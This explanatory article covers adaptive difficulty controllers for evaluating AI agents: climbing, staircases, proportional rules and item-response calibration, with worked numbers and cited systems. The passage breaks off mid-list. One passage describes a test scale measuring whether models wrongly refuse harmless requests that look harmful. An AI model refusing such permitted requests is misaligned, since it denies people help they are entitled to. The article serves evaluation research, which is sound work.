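# Adaptive difficulty escalation in the evaluation of AI agents

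## What an adaptive difficulty controller does

Adaptive difficulty escalation tests AI agents by setting the difficulty of each new task according to the results so far. An agent here is a language model with the software and tools that let it act over several steps, for example by searching the web, opening pages and running code. The evaluator starts the agent on an easy task and makes the tasks harder until the agent fails, or until one of two competing agents pulls ahead. The controller is the part of the evaluation that sets the next difficulty. The idea is older than AI. In a hearing test, an audiologist gradually makes a tone quieter until the patient stops responding, then turns it up again.

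### Why fixed tests stop working

A fixed test gives every agent the same tasks, so scores are easy to compare as long as the tasks are neither far too easy nor far too hard for the agents. When tasks are too easy, the strong agents all score close to 100% and the test can't separate them, which is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect is the same problem with tasks that are too hard, where the weak agents all score close to zero. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which Claude Opus scored 91.3% and Qwen Plus 90.4%. On the harder SuperGPQA, the gap between the two models was more than 20%.

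The best scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from near zero to near the maximum in fourteen months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched the benchmark on 11 July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems of the kind that take a specialist hours or days. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). A few days later, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, put the best score at 6.3%, for OpenAI's o4-mini, with most leading models at 0%. Scores normally count only the private problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 48 of these, so 6.3% means three problems solved. When most models solve nothing, their scores give little evidence of which is better.

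By September 2026 the problem was instead that top scores were close to the maximum. On the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI had corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which left 43 problems, two of them public. A score of 97.6% corresponds to missing one of the 41 private problems. 量子位 reports that Epoch AI has since declared the set saturated, after Astra solved the one problem that no model had solved before.

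It is harder to say how much the models improved over those months, because the problems changed and Epoch AI had also made the limit on how much text a model could process per problem ten times higher in November 2025. But the benchmark clearly separates the top models less well. 量子位 gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2%, while OpenAI gives it 87.8%. The difference is one problem out of 41, and it determines whether Fable 5 is ahead of Fable 5.1 or level with it.

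Harder problems bring back the floor effect, in which models of different ability all score at or near zero. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave five models 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each attempt. A pre-release version of Astra resolved two of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none, so the test did not separate models whose Tier 4 scores differ by several points.

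Test makers usually respond to saturation by publishing a harder edition, which then saturates too. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025) argues for reporting results along a scale of complexity instead of as a single average. An adaptive controller uses such a scale during the test to search for the range where a particular agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and draws most of the tasks from that range.

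### The loop, part by part

Adaptive evaluations differ in their details, but they share a loop with seven parts: a source of tasks, one or more difficulty settings, an attempt, grading, an update rule, a stopping rule and a reported result. A small web-research test shows how these parts fit together.

The task source may be a bank of ready-made tasks, a program that generates them, or an examiner, meaning a language model that writes the tasks, grades the answers, or both. Suppose the source here is an examiner with access to linked web pages about famous towers. The controller can't raise the difficulty beyond the hardest task the source can supply.

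Difficulty settings are the quantities that the controller can change. Web-research tests commonly have two, depth and breadth. Depth is the number of steps needed to reach the answer, where each step needs the result of the one before. "In what year did the tower named after the engineer of the Statue of Liberty's iron frame open?" has a depth of two, because the agent must identify Gustave Eiffel before it can look up the year. Breadth is the number of separate facts a task requires. "In what years did the Eiffel Tower, Blackpool Tower and Tokyo Tower open?" has a breadth of three. The agent can look up the years in any order, and a mistake about one does not affect the others. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a system that escalates web-research tasks for pairs of agents, calls breadth "width".

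A setting is only a stand-in for difficulty. Many language models could answer all of these tower questions from memory, whatever their nominal depth. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out more generally that memorisation makes a task easier for reasons unrelated to the ability under test, and that a task can also look easy because it is open to shortcuts. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guideline for writing tests of agents that work at a computer's command line, advises against using breadth to make a task harder by adding more of the same, arguing that real difficulty is conceptual. That seems too strict for research work, where the user may need forty suppliers kept straight in one table, but a longer task does place a different kind of demand on an agent than a harder line of reasoning.

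The agent attempts the task inside a harness, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory and limits its steps and time. In the example, the first task has a depth and breadth of one: "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?" The agent searches, opens a page and answers 1889.

The grader compares the answer with a rubric, which lists the facts a correct answer must contain and the conditions it must meet. This rubric has one entry, the year 1889, and the agent passes. Longer tasks need longer rubrics, and the evaluator has to decide in advance whether two correct facts out of three earn a pass, a failure or partial credit. Some evaluations have no pass mark, and the grader instead compares two agents' answers to the same task.

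The update rule uses the grade to set the next difficulty. A simple rule raises depth by one step after each success, so the agent now gets the question about the engineer of the Statue of Liberty's frame. It answers 1889 again and passes. The next question, at depth three, is who was president of France in the year that engineer's tower opened. The agent answers Jules Grévy, but the right answer is Sadi Carnot. Grévy was president in 1886, when the Statue of Liberty was dedicated, so the agent probably used the date of the wrong monument. Other update rules, such as a staircase that lowers the difficulty after each failure, would now give the agent an easier task.

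The stopping rule here ends the test at the first failure. An evaluator could instead stop after a set number of tasks, when the money runs out, or when the estimate of the agent's ability is precise enough.

The last part is the reported result, here "fails at depth three". This result rests on only three questions, and the agent failed the last one because it confused two monuments. The agent was not given a second try or another question of depth three, so it is unknown whether it would make the same mistake again.

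### The success curve

Agents rarely go from always succeeding to always failing in one step. Between the tasks an agent nearly always gets right and those it nearly always gets wrong lies a stretch where the outcome varies from task to task and from one attempt to the next. The success curve describes this stretch by giving the probability that an agent succeeds as a function of task difficulty. A common formula for it is the logistic curve:

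p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here p is the probability of success, and ability and difficulty are numbers on the same scale. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, provides ways to estimate both from test results. p depends only on the gap between them. If the agent's ability is 2 units above the difficulty, exp(−2) is about 0.135 and p is 1/1.135, or about 88%. If ability and difficulty are equal, exp(0) is 1 and p is 1/2, or 50%. If ability is 2 units below the difficulty, exp(2) is about 7.39 and p is 1/8.39, or about 12%.

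Measured curves fall in roughly this way. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026) reports how often language models correctly added up lists of numbers as the lists grew longer. GPT-4 Turbo kept a higher success rate than the GPT-3.5 Turbo models before declining in a similar way. Two more recent models, tested on lists of up to 48 numbers, also declined, but only on longer lists.

The length of a list is an obvious measure of how hard it is to add up, but agents' tasks seldom have such a measure. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* notes that things people find straightforward, such as navigating an interactive text menu, can stop an agent completely, and that testing a task on actual models often shows that its author misjudged its difficulty. The logistic formula ranks all tasks in a single order of difficulty for every agent, so it can't fit both an agent that finds menus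 harder than algebra and one that finds the reverse.

### Three things called a capability boundary

Evaluators use the phrase "capability boundary" for at least three different quantities, and they can differ widely for the same agent.

One meaning of an agent's "boundary" is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Wang and colleagues define the term this way, and "boundary" has this meaning when used alone. They argue that tasks near this point are the most informative, because the result is predictable when the agent almost always passes or almost always fails. The 50% threshold is a convention, and a rather lenient one for anyone who plans to rely on the agent. Under the logistic formula, an agent reaches 90% success only on tasks about 2.2 units easier than its boundary.

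Another is the first level that the agent fails, which is what the tower test reported. It sounds like a rougher version of the 50% point, but it depends heavily on luck and on the design of the test. Take an agent with an ability of 4, and give it one task at difficulty 1, one at difficulty 2 and so on until it fails. The logistic formula gives these chances:

| Difficulty | Chance of success on the task | Chance that the first failure comes here |
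|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 11% |
| 3 | 73% | 23% |
| 4 | 50% | 31% |
| 5 | 27% | 22% |
| 6 | 12% | 7% |
| 7 or more | 5% or less | 1% |

In 39% of runs the agent fails before it reaches difficulty 4, its 50% point. If the difficulty instead rises in half-steps from 1, the agent faces six tasks below difficulty 4 rather than three, and its chance of failing at least one of them rises to about 71%. The agent's ability is the same in both tests, but it has more chances to fail in the second, so a first failure means little unless the evaluator also states how many tasks came before it.

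Evaluators who compare agents in pairs often use the phrase differently, to mean the level at which one agent succeeds and the other fails, or one gives a clearly better answer. Gao and colleagues use it this way because their controller escalates tasks mainly to identify a clear winner.

A separation can rank two agents without locating the limit of either. If agents with abilities of 5 and 3 attempt a single task of difficulty 4, the chance that the stronger one passes and the weaker one fails is about 53%. If the stronger agent's ability is 9, the chance is about 73%. A separation is therefore common in both pairs, although the task is close to one winner's limit and far below the other's. The winner has passed every task so far, which shows at most that its limit may be higher. The loser has failed only once, and a first failure depends partly on luck. If the grader compares answers side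 by side, the loser may not have failed at all, because one of two correct answers can still be fuller or clearer.

The level of separation also depends on the opponent, since the same agent will tend to separate early from a much weaker opponent and late from a close one. Even ranking the agents takes more than one task, because if two identical agents, each with an ability of 4, attempt a single task of difficulty 4, one will pass and the other will fail half the time.

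### The same loop in training

Developers also use these controllers in training, to give agents useful practice. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The agent earns no reward on a task it never solves, so there is nothing to strengthen, and it learns little from a task it always solves. Developers therefore try to use tasks that the agent solves only some of the time, and raise the difficulty as it improves.

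A training controller can do things that would make an evaluation inaccurate. It can repeat a task that produces fast progress or drop a group of tasks on which the agent is stuck, and "level six" does not need to mean the same difficulty in every training run. The agent's success curve also moves as the agent learns, and the controller follows it. In an evaluation, the agent has to stay the same from the first task to the last. If the evaluator repeats a task that the agent has already seen, or leaves out the ones it finds hardest, the reported boundary will be too high.

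## Rules for raising and lowering difficulty

The tower test used the simplest update rule, raising the difficulty after every success and stopping at the first failure. More refined rules continue after a failure, combine several attempts, or respond to how good an answer was. If the test runs long enough, many of these rules keep the difficulty near the level where the agent succeeds at a fixed rate, and that rate determines which point on the success curve the test measures.

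### Climbing until the first failure

Climbing moves the agent up a level after each pass and ends the test at the first failure, so it doesn't settle at any success rate.

Suppose an agent with an ability of 5 faces levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its chance of passing each level follows the logistic success curve. Its boundary is level 5. With one attempt per level, the highest level it passes before its first failure averages only about 3.7. The agent passes the first four levels 98%, 95%, 88% and 73% of the time, but it passes all four in a row in only 60% of runs.

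Now suppose the evaluator allows three attempts at each level and counts the level as passed if any of them succeeds. The average rises to about 5.5, although the agent is the same. Other pass marks give other results:

| What the agent must do at each level | Average highest level passed |
|---|---|
| Succeed in all of three attempts | 2.6 |
| Succeed in its only attempt | 3.7 |
| Succeed in at least two of three attempts | 4.2 |
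| Succeed in at least one of three attempts | 5.5 |

The 5.5 looks like the best estimate of a boundary at 5 only because two errors partly cancel. Stopping at the first failure lowers the result, while accepting any success raises it. At level 6 the agent succeeds in 27% of single attempts but has a 61% chance of at least one success in three. Counting any success may be reasonable, for example if the user can run three versions of a program and see at once which one works. For a user who gets one answer and can't check it, the result is too high.

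Climbing has long been used in hearing research, where it is called the "method of limits". *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) lists two weaknesses. Most attempts are made far from the 50% point that the tester wants to find, and the estimate can be substantially biased by an amount that depends on the step size and the starting level. As described earlier, half-steps make an early failure more likely. A higher starting level has the opposite effect. If the test begins at level 4 and credits the agent with the three levels below, the average result with one attempt per level rises from 3.7 to 4.2.

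Repeating the climb doesn't remove this bias. The average of three climbs varies less than a single climb, but it still centres on 3.7.

### Staircases

A staircase continues after a failure. In its simplest form, the one-up-one-down staircase, the controller raises the difficulty by one step after a success and lowers it by one step after a failure. The difficulty tends to rise where the agent succeeds more than half the time and to fall where it succeeds less than half the time, so the staircase settles around a success rate of 50%. (In a hearing test the volume moves the other way, because a quieter tone is harder to hear.)

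Here is one possible run with the same agent, starting at level 1:

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Result | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Reversal | | | | peak | valley | | | peak | | valley | | peak | valley |

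A reversal is a point where the difficulty changes direction. This run has six, at levels 4, 3, 6, 4, 6 and 5, which average about 4.7. A climbing test would have ended at the fourth attempt with a result of level 3. The staircase recovers from that early failure because the agent soon gets another task at level 4 and passes it.

Levitt recommends continuing until there are at least six or eight reversals, then averaging the peaks and valleys of an even number of runs. A run is a series of steps in one direction. This average doesn't require assuming an exact formula for the success curve, although it works best when the curve is roughly symmetric around its midpoint. In experiments with fewer than 30 attempts, it was more efficient than fitting a curve by maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method.

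An evaluator may care more about the difficulty at which an agent is fairly reliable than the one at which it succeeds half the time. Levitt describes a version that raises the difficulty only after two successes in a row at the same level, and lowers it after any failure. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the chance of two successes is p². The difficulty is equally likely to go up or down when p² = 0.5, which gives p = 0.707, so this staircase settles at a success rate of 70.7%. The agent with an ability of 5 has that success rate at a difficulty of about 4.1. Requiring three successes in a row raises the rate to 79.4%, and requiring four raises it to 84.1%.

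These rules reach only certain success rates. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, proposed a way to reach any rate by making the steps in the two directions unequal. The staircase settles where the upward and downward movements balance:

step up × p = step down × (1 − p)

To target a 75% success rate, the controller raises the difficulty by one step after each success and lowers it by three steps after each failure. For 90%, the downward step has to be nine times the upward step. In Kaernbach's simulations, the method at 75% produced about 5% less error than the two-successes rule. Evaluators probably benefit more from being able to choose the reliability they want to measure and then calculate the steps.

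### Bias, spread and the cost of attempts

The table below gives two kinds of error in the estimate, bias and spread, for the agent with an ability of 5, calculated from the probabilities of all possible runs. Bias is the gap between the average result and the true value. Spread is the standard deviation of the results, which is roughly how far a single run's result typically falls from the average.

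| Rule, with steps of one level | Average number of attempts | Average result | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One climb from level 1 | 5 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Average of three climbs from level 1 | 14 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Staircase from level 1, six reversals | 13 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Same staircase, ignoring the first two reversals | 13 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Staircase from level 9, six reversals | 13 | 5.4 | 0.8 |

Three climbs take about as much testing as one staircase and have about the same spread, but their bias is three times as large. The staircase also has some bias, because its first reversals tend to lie on the side it started from. Starting at level 1 makes the agent look slightly weaker, and starting at level 9 makes it look slightly stronger. Ignoring the first two reversals removes about half of this error and leaves the spread almost unchanged. Evaluators who compare two agents should therefore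 start both at the same level or, better, start each near its expected boundary.

Larger steps reduce bias but increase the spread of the estimates. Kaernbach simulated 10,000 runs for each of several step sizes. When the steps were too small, short runs often failed to reach the right region, so their estimates stayed close to the starting level. Large steps reached the region quickly but then jumped around it, which made long runs less precise. The best step was about one sixth of the distance over which the success rate rose from 60% to 90%, on a curve where guessing alone gave 50%. Steps that were too small did more harm than steps that were too large.

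A controller can also begin with large steps and shrink them. *Vibration perception threshold assessments*, a study of the weakest vibration people can feel, used a staircase with steps of 5% until the second reversal and 2% after that. Agent tests often can't do this, because the smallest change available is a whole reasoning step, such as from two to three.

More attempts reduce the spread, but the error shrinks only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes about four times as many. Stricter success rates require still more attempts. *Psychophysical measurements in children* reports a simulation in which a staircase requiring two successes in a row needed 67 attempts on average to complete 20 reversals, while one requiring three needed 146. These numbers are manageable when each attempt is a beep that takes a few seconds. At the $300 per attempt that Adamczewski and Bloom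 allowed for open mathematical problems, 67 attempts could cost about $20,000 for a single agent.

Evaluators therefore have a strong incentive to stop early, and their choice of stopping rule also matters. Stopping after a fixed number of attempts makes the budget predictable, but some runs will end before they reach the boundary. Stopping after a fixed number of reversals ensures that the difficulty has changed direction several times, though the number of attempts varies from run to run. Stopping at the first failure takes the fewest attempts and produces the bias described above.

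### Adjusting in proportion to the success rate

A staircase makes the same change after a narrow failure as after a hopeless one, because it uses one result at a time. If the agent attempts several tasks before each update, the controller can use the share of tasks solved and make a larger change when that share is further from the target.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, use such a rule to train language models on reasoning problems. Their system turns programming-contest problems into generators that can produce endless new examples, and sets the difficulty through quantities such as the length of a list or the number of connections in a network. After each batch, the controller applies this formula:

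next difficulty = current difficulty + β × (accuracy − τ)

Accuracy is the share of the batch that the model got right, τ is the target accuracy, and β controls how strongly the difficulty reacts. The controller keeps the difficulty between zero and the highest available level. The difficulty stops changing on average when accuracy equals τ, so the model's success rate settles at the target the developer chooses.

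Suppose τ is 0.5 and β is 2. A model that solves nine out of ten problems at level 3 moves to 3 + 2 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 3.8. The generator can only produce problems at whole levels, so it makes eight of the next ten at level 4 and two at level 3, which gives an average of 3.8.

With only one attempt per batch, accuracy is either 1 or 0, and the formula becomes a staircase. With the same values of τ and β, each success adds one level and each failure subtracts one, as in the run above. If τ is 0.75 instead, a success adds 0.5 and a failure subtracts 1.5, which is Kaernbach's three-to-one rule. Proportional control adds averaging within each batch. For a model at its boundary, chance alone moves the difficulty by a full level after a single attempt, but typically by only about a third of a level after a batch of ten. However, each update then requires ten times as many attempts.

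SCALER's other rules suit training better than measurement. The system retires a problem generator when its difficulty has stopped rising over the last ten steps, when the model has solved nothing for five steps in a row, or when it has spent five steps at the highest level. In an evaluation, however, the point where difficulty levels off may be the result the evaluator wants. Level numbers also aren't comparable across generators. Level 15 is a list of 51 numbers in one of the published examples and a set of 1,153 problems to choose from in another. Xu and colleagues judge the controller by how much the trained models improve, so their experiments don't show how accurately it locates a boundary.

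### Coarse levels chosen from graded answers

Some evaluations have an examiner write new questions during the test, and the examiner can't finely control how hard they are. Their controllers use a few broad levels, or a rough numerical scale, and combine the grades so far into a running average. (DR-Arena, which compares two agents, instead looks up its next move in a table.)

*JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses three difficulty levels: Easy, Medium and Hard. The examiner first asks three questions from an existing benchmark, then asks follow-up questions for up to three rounds. A correct answer earns 1 point at Easy, 1.5 at Medium and 2 at Hard, and benchmark questions without a difficulty label count as Medium. The controller sets the next question's difficulty from the average points per question so far: Easy for 0.5 or less, Medium for above 0.5 and up to 1, and Hard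 for above 1.

A model that gets two of three unlabelled opening questions right has an average of exactly 1, so it receives a Medium question. If it answers correctly, its average rises to 1.125 and the next question is Hard.

This rule does not settle at a single success rate. In a long test, a model would stay at Hard if it answered more than half of the Hard questions correctly, but it would need to answer more than two thirds of the Medium questions correctly to move up. A model that does well at Medium and badly at Hard would move back and forth between the two.

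The running average also gives the opening questions a lasting effect. Shi and colleagues intend this, and prove that the longer a model has stayed at one level, the longer the series of correct answers it needs to move up. In the published algorithm, which adds one question per round, a model that misses all three unlabelled opening questions can't leave Easy, even if it answers every follow-up correctly. After three correct Easy answers, its average is 3/6, and it needs more than 0.5 to move up. A model that gets one opening question right can reach Medium but never Hard. The running average makes the level more stable, but three unlucky answers can hide what the model can do.

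Shi and colleagues test their system indirectly, by having the examiner write advice based on the model's answers and the model retake the opening questions with that advice. On medical exam questions, GLM4-Flash, the weakest model tested, improved by 12.7 percentage points with the full system and by 9.6 points without the adaptive difficulty. For GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, the difference between the two versions was about half a point. Adapting the difficulty therefore seems to help the examiner find useful gaps, at least in a weak model, but these results don't establish that Easy, Medium or Hard was the right level for the model.

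The Agent-Testing Agent, which Komoravolu and Mrini (2026), in *Agent-Testing Agent*, built to find weaknesses in conversational agents, uses a difficulty scale from 1 to 10. An examiner plays a user with a particular personality and goal, holds a conversation with the agent, and grades it from 1 to 10. The first conversation has a difficulty of 5.5. After each one, the controller calculates an adjusted difficulty:

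adjusted difficulty = difficulty + 3 × (2σ((score − 5.5) / 2) − 1)

Here σ is the logistic function from the success curve, and it keeps any single change below three points. The next difficulty is a weighted average of all the adjusted values so far. Scores close to 5.5 get the most weight, because Komoravolu and Mrini consider a conversation less informative if the agent found it very easy or very hard. If the agent scores 8, 4 and 6 in three conversations, the difficulty goes from 5.5 to 7.2, then 6.5, then 6.7. The system stops after the third conversation and reports 6.7.

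The rule moves the difficulty toward the level at which the agent scores 5.5. That score is a quality grade, not a success rate, so it can't be compared directly with the 50% point of a staircase. The weighting can also give an agent with lower scores a higher result. Scores of 10, 10 and 10 lead to a final difficulty of 9.3, but scores of 10, 8 and 8 lead to 9.4, because the lower-scoring agent's later conversations count for more in the average.

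How the examiner writes its tests may matter more than the formula. Komoravolu and Mrini also ran a reduced version of the system that could not read the agent's code or search the web before writing its tests. For an agent that writes Wikipedia-style articles, the score for keeping track of context rose from 4.3 with the full system to 8.5 with the reduced one, while the score for citations fell from 6.0 to 1.7. These differences are large for a ten-point scale, but some may be due to chance because each system held only three conversations per weakness.

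### When levels are misordered or run out

Levitt lists four assumptions that testers usually make when they use a staircase. The only essential one is that success becomes less likely as difficulty rises, at least in the range being tested. Examiners who label their own questions Easy or Hard can easily break this assumption.

A single mislabeled level can keep a staircase below an agent's true ability. Suppose the tasks at level 4 are really as hard as those at level 7, while all the other levels are labeled correctly. The agent with an ability of 5 now passes level 3 88% of the time and level 4 only 12% of the time. A long one-up-one-down staircase will spend about three quarters of its attempts on levels 3 and 4, and its average level will be about 3.8. The agent could pass half the tasks at level 5, but it rarely gets there. More attempts will make the estimate more precise but won't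 correct the error.

UK Biobank, a large British health study, gave participants an adaptive vocabulary test in which they chose which of four pictures matched a written word. Everyone started with the same easy word and saw between 20 and 30 words from a set of 340. After each answer, the program estimated the participant's vocabulary from all the answers so far and used the estimate to set the difficulty of the next word. *Neural correlates of cognitive ability and visuo-motor speed* (Giunchiglia, Curtis and colleagues, 2023), which analysed the results of 33,890 people who completed the test, calls this rule a staircase, but it is a related statistical method.

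Among people of medium and high ability, the difficulty levelled off or began to fall after at most five words. Giunchiglia and colleagues conclude that the program had run out of words that its scale rated as harder. They then rated the words again using IDoCT, which estimates difficulty and ability together from the speed and accuracy of people's answers. On the new scale, the test did not appear to get harder as it went on. "Buffet" was among the five hardest words and "fabricate" among the five easiest.

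As a result, the original scores formed two peaks near the top of the scale instead of one in the middle, and some people who answered most questions correctly and quickly received low scores. When 4,962 participants retook the test, the original scores from their two attempts had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.77 for the ability scores from IDoCT.

A staircase can level off either because it has found the agent's limit or because it has run out of harder tasks. The success rate on the plateau shows which has happened. If the hardest available tasks are at level 3, the agent with an ability of 5 will spend nearly nine in ten attempts at that level and pass 88% of them, far above the 50% at which the staircase should settle. An evaluator who reports only the final level will wrongly put the agent's limit at 3.

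A stopping rule can catch some of these cases. The vibration study ended a run if the participant missed three vibrations at full strength or reported feeling three at zero strength. No run ended for the first reason, but one participant did report three vibrations at zero strength.

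## Placing an agent on a calibrated difficulty scale

A staircase works only if its levels are in order of difficulty. Item response theory estimates each task's difficulty from earlier test-takers' results, then uses those estimates to place a new test-taker on the same scale.

### Calibrating tasks on reference models

The evaluator first gives the same tasks to a group of reference models. Suppose one of them passes task A in 50% of attempts and task B in 27%. On the logistic success curve, its ability equals the difficulty of A and is one unit, called a logit, below that of B, so B is one logit harder. A stronger model that passes A 73% of the time should pass B 50% of the time, which again puts the tasks one logit apart. Real results rarely fit the curve this neatly, so a program calibrates the scale by searching for the abilities and difficulties that make all the observed results most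 probable.

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the evaluator has to choose a zero point, such as the average ability of the reference models.

The logistic curve used so far, which describes each task by its difficulty alone, is known as the Rasch model. A fuller version has two more numbers for each task:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

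Here a is the task's discrimination, or how steeply success rises with ability, and c is the success rate of the weakest test-takers, for example through guessing. Setting a to 1 and c to 0 gives the Rasch model. On a multiple-choice question with c = 0.25, a model whose ability equals the difficulty passes 62.5% of the time, so "difficulty" in this version is not quite the 50% point that defines a capability boundary.

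### Choosing the next task

With the difficulties fixed, the evaluator only has to estimate the new agent's ability. Under the Rasch model, the best-fitting ability is the one at which the expected number of passes equals the number the agent achieved. The staircase run shown earlier had nine passes in 13 attempts. An agent with an ability of 5 would average 8.4 passes on those tasks, and one with an ability of 5.3 would average nine, so the estimate is 5.3. Averaging the reversals gave 4.7. The true value was 5, so both estimates were off by 0.3, and this run doesn't favour either method. But the new estimate uses every attempt and comes with a standard error, here about 0.7.

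If the agent has passed every task so far, the ability estimate that best fits its results is infinite. Adaptive tests avoid this by starting from a rough assumption about which abilities are plausible. This assumption matters less as results accumulate.

The standard error is one divided by the square root of the total information from all attempts. Under the Rasch model, the information from one attempt is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of passing. At p = 0.5 this is 0.25, and at p = 0.95 it is 0.0475, about a fifth as much. A standard error of 0.3 therefore takes 45 attempts on tasks that the agent passes half the time, or 234 on tasks that it passes 95% of the time.

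The controller picks the task that provides the most information at the current ability estimate, lets the agent attempt it, updates the estimate and picks again. It stops when the estimate's standard error falls below a set limit. Unlike a staircase, it can jump several difficulty levels at once.

When tasks differ in discrimination, the information a task provides is a² × p(1 − p), assuming the agent can't pass by guessing. A task with a discrimination of 2 that the agent passes 88% of the time provides 0.42, compared with 0.25 for a task with a discrimination of 1 that it passes 50% of the time. The controller therefore favours tasks with high discrimination as well as those near the boundary, which helps only if the evaluator has estimated the discriminations well.

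### Shorter versions of existing benchmarks

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this method to six existing benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 language models on a public leaderboard, with a separate scale for each benchmark. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during their training. A model's answers go from near-random to much better over that period, so no single set of questions suits it throughout.

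To find out where the gains came from, Hofmann and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. Both used random questions, but one reported the percentage correct and the other an ability estimate. These are the results with 100 questions per benchmark:

| Method | Error in predicting rank on a related benchmark | Fluctuation during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 16.9 | 19.8 |
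| Random questions, ability estimate | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive questions, ability estimate | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Lower is better in both columns. Accounting for the difficulty and discrimination of the questions produced most of the improvement in prediction, and choosing questions adaptively produced most of the improvement in stability. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, the adaptive method did better on both measures than random sampling with fifty times as many questions. It also largely avoided questions with wrong answer keys, because these tend to discriminate poorly. There was about one such question per hundred adaptive tests of 100 questions, compared with 75 per hundred random tests of the same length.

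The number of questions needed for a given precision changed as a model trained. For one model on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it rose from around 20 early in training to more than 80 midway. A test of fixed length would have used more questions than necessary early on or been too imprecise midway.

The method works less well for models stronger than those used for calibration. Questions that none of the 102 models answered correctly all receive the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches these questions, which the scale can't rank by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models.

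Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated their system, ATLAS, on a much larger group of models, between 3,467 and 4,680 per benchmark. This let them also estimate a guessing level for each question. The controller starts with an ability estimate of zero and chooses at random among the five most informative questions, so that models don't all get the same ones. It gives at least 30 questions and stops when the standard error falls to a set limit.

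The next table shows the results with the strictest limit, 0.1. The error is the average distance from the ability estimated with all the questions.

| Benchmark | Questions available | Questions ATLAS asked | Error of ATLAS | Error of 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 |
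| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 |

The short test uses far fewer items, but its errors are often larger than expected from the stopping rule. A standard error of 0.1 should correspond to an average error of about 0.08, but the average error is near 0.15 on three of the five benchmarks. This is partly because Li and colleagues used one estimation formula for the full set and another for the short test. When they used the same formula for both, the error on HellaSwag fell to 0.087, but it stayed near 0.14 on WinoGrande and GSM8K. Evaluators who stop at a set standard error should therefore check, for at least a few models, that the short test agrees with a much longer one.

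### Extending the scale with new tasks

Both systems need a large bank of questions that many models have already answered. Wang and colleagues designed Dynamic Boundary Evaluation for subjects that have no such bank, and for models too strong or too weak for the tasks in an existing one. They built separate scales for four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following precise instructions, and sticking to a correct answer when the user disputes it.

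The nine reference models have between 4 and 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Each task consists of a plain request and up to three additions that make it harder, which Wang and colleagues call skills. A request to describe a bicycle, for example, could gain a word limit and a ban on commas. For each kind of behaviour, they combined requests and skills at random into 500 tasks and planned for every reference model to attempt every task 40 times, or 180,000 attempts in all. (Dropping hopeless tasks after 14 attempts per model saves about 15% of this on average.)

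Repeated attempts help separate chance from a poor fit between the scale and the model. If the scale predicts that a model will pass a task half the time, one pass is no evidence against that prediction, but 36 passes out of 40 suggest the task is easier for this model than the scale implies.

Next, they kept only the tasks that at least one reference model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. If eight models always pass a task and the ninth always fails it, the average pass rate is 89%, but the task's difficulty could lie almost anywhere between the ability of the ninth model and those of the others. Between 183 and 416 tasks per scale met this criterion. These form the anchor set, whose difficulties stay fixed when a new model takes the test.

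The new model starts with five anchor tasks that range from easy to hard. The controller then repeatedly chooses the most informative anchor left. The model attempts each anchor 40 times. The controller stops when the ability estimate has changed by less than 0.02 for three anchors in a row, or after choosing 50 anchors. A full test therefore takes between 320 and 2,200 attempts.

If the estimate is more than 0.5 units outside the range of the reference models for two rounds in a row, the system searches for new tasks near the model's boundary. In each round of the search, it:

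- picks a plain request, a number of skills from zero to three, and a compatible set of skills
- combines them into a task and measures the model's pass rate p
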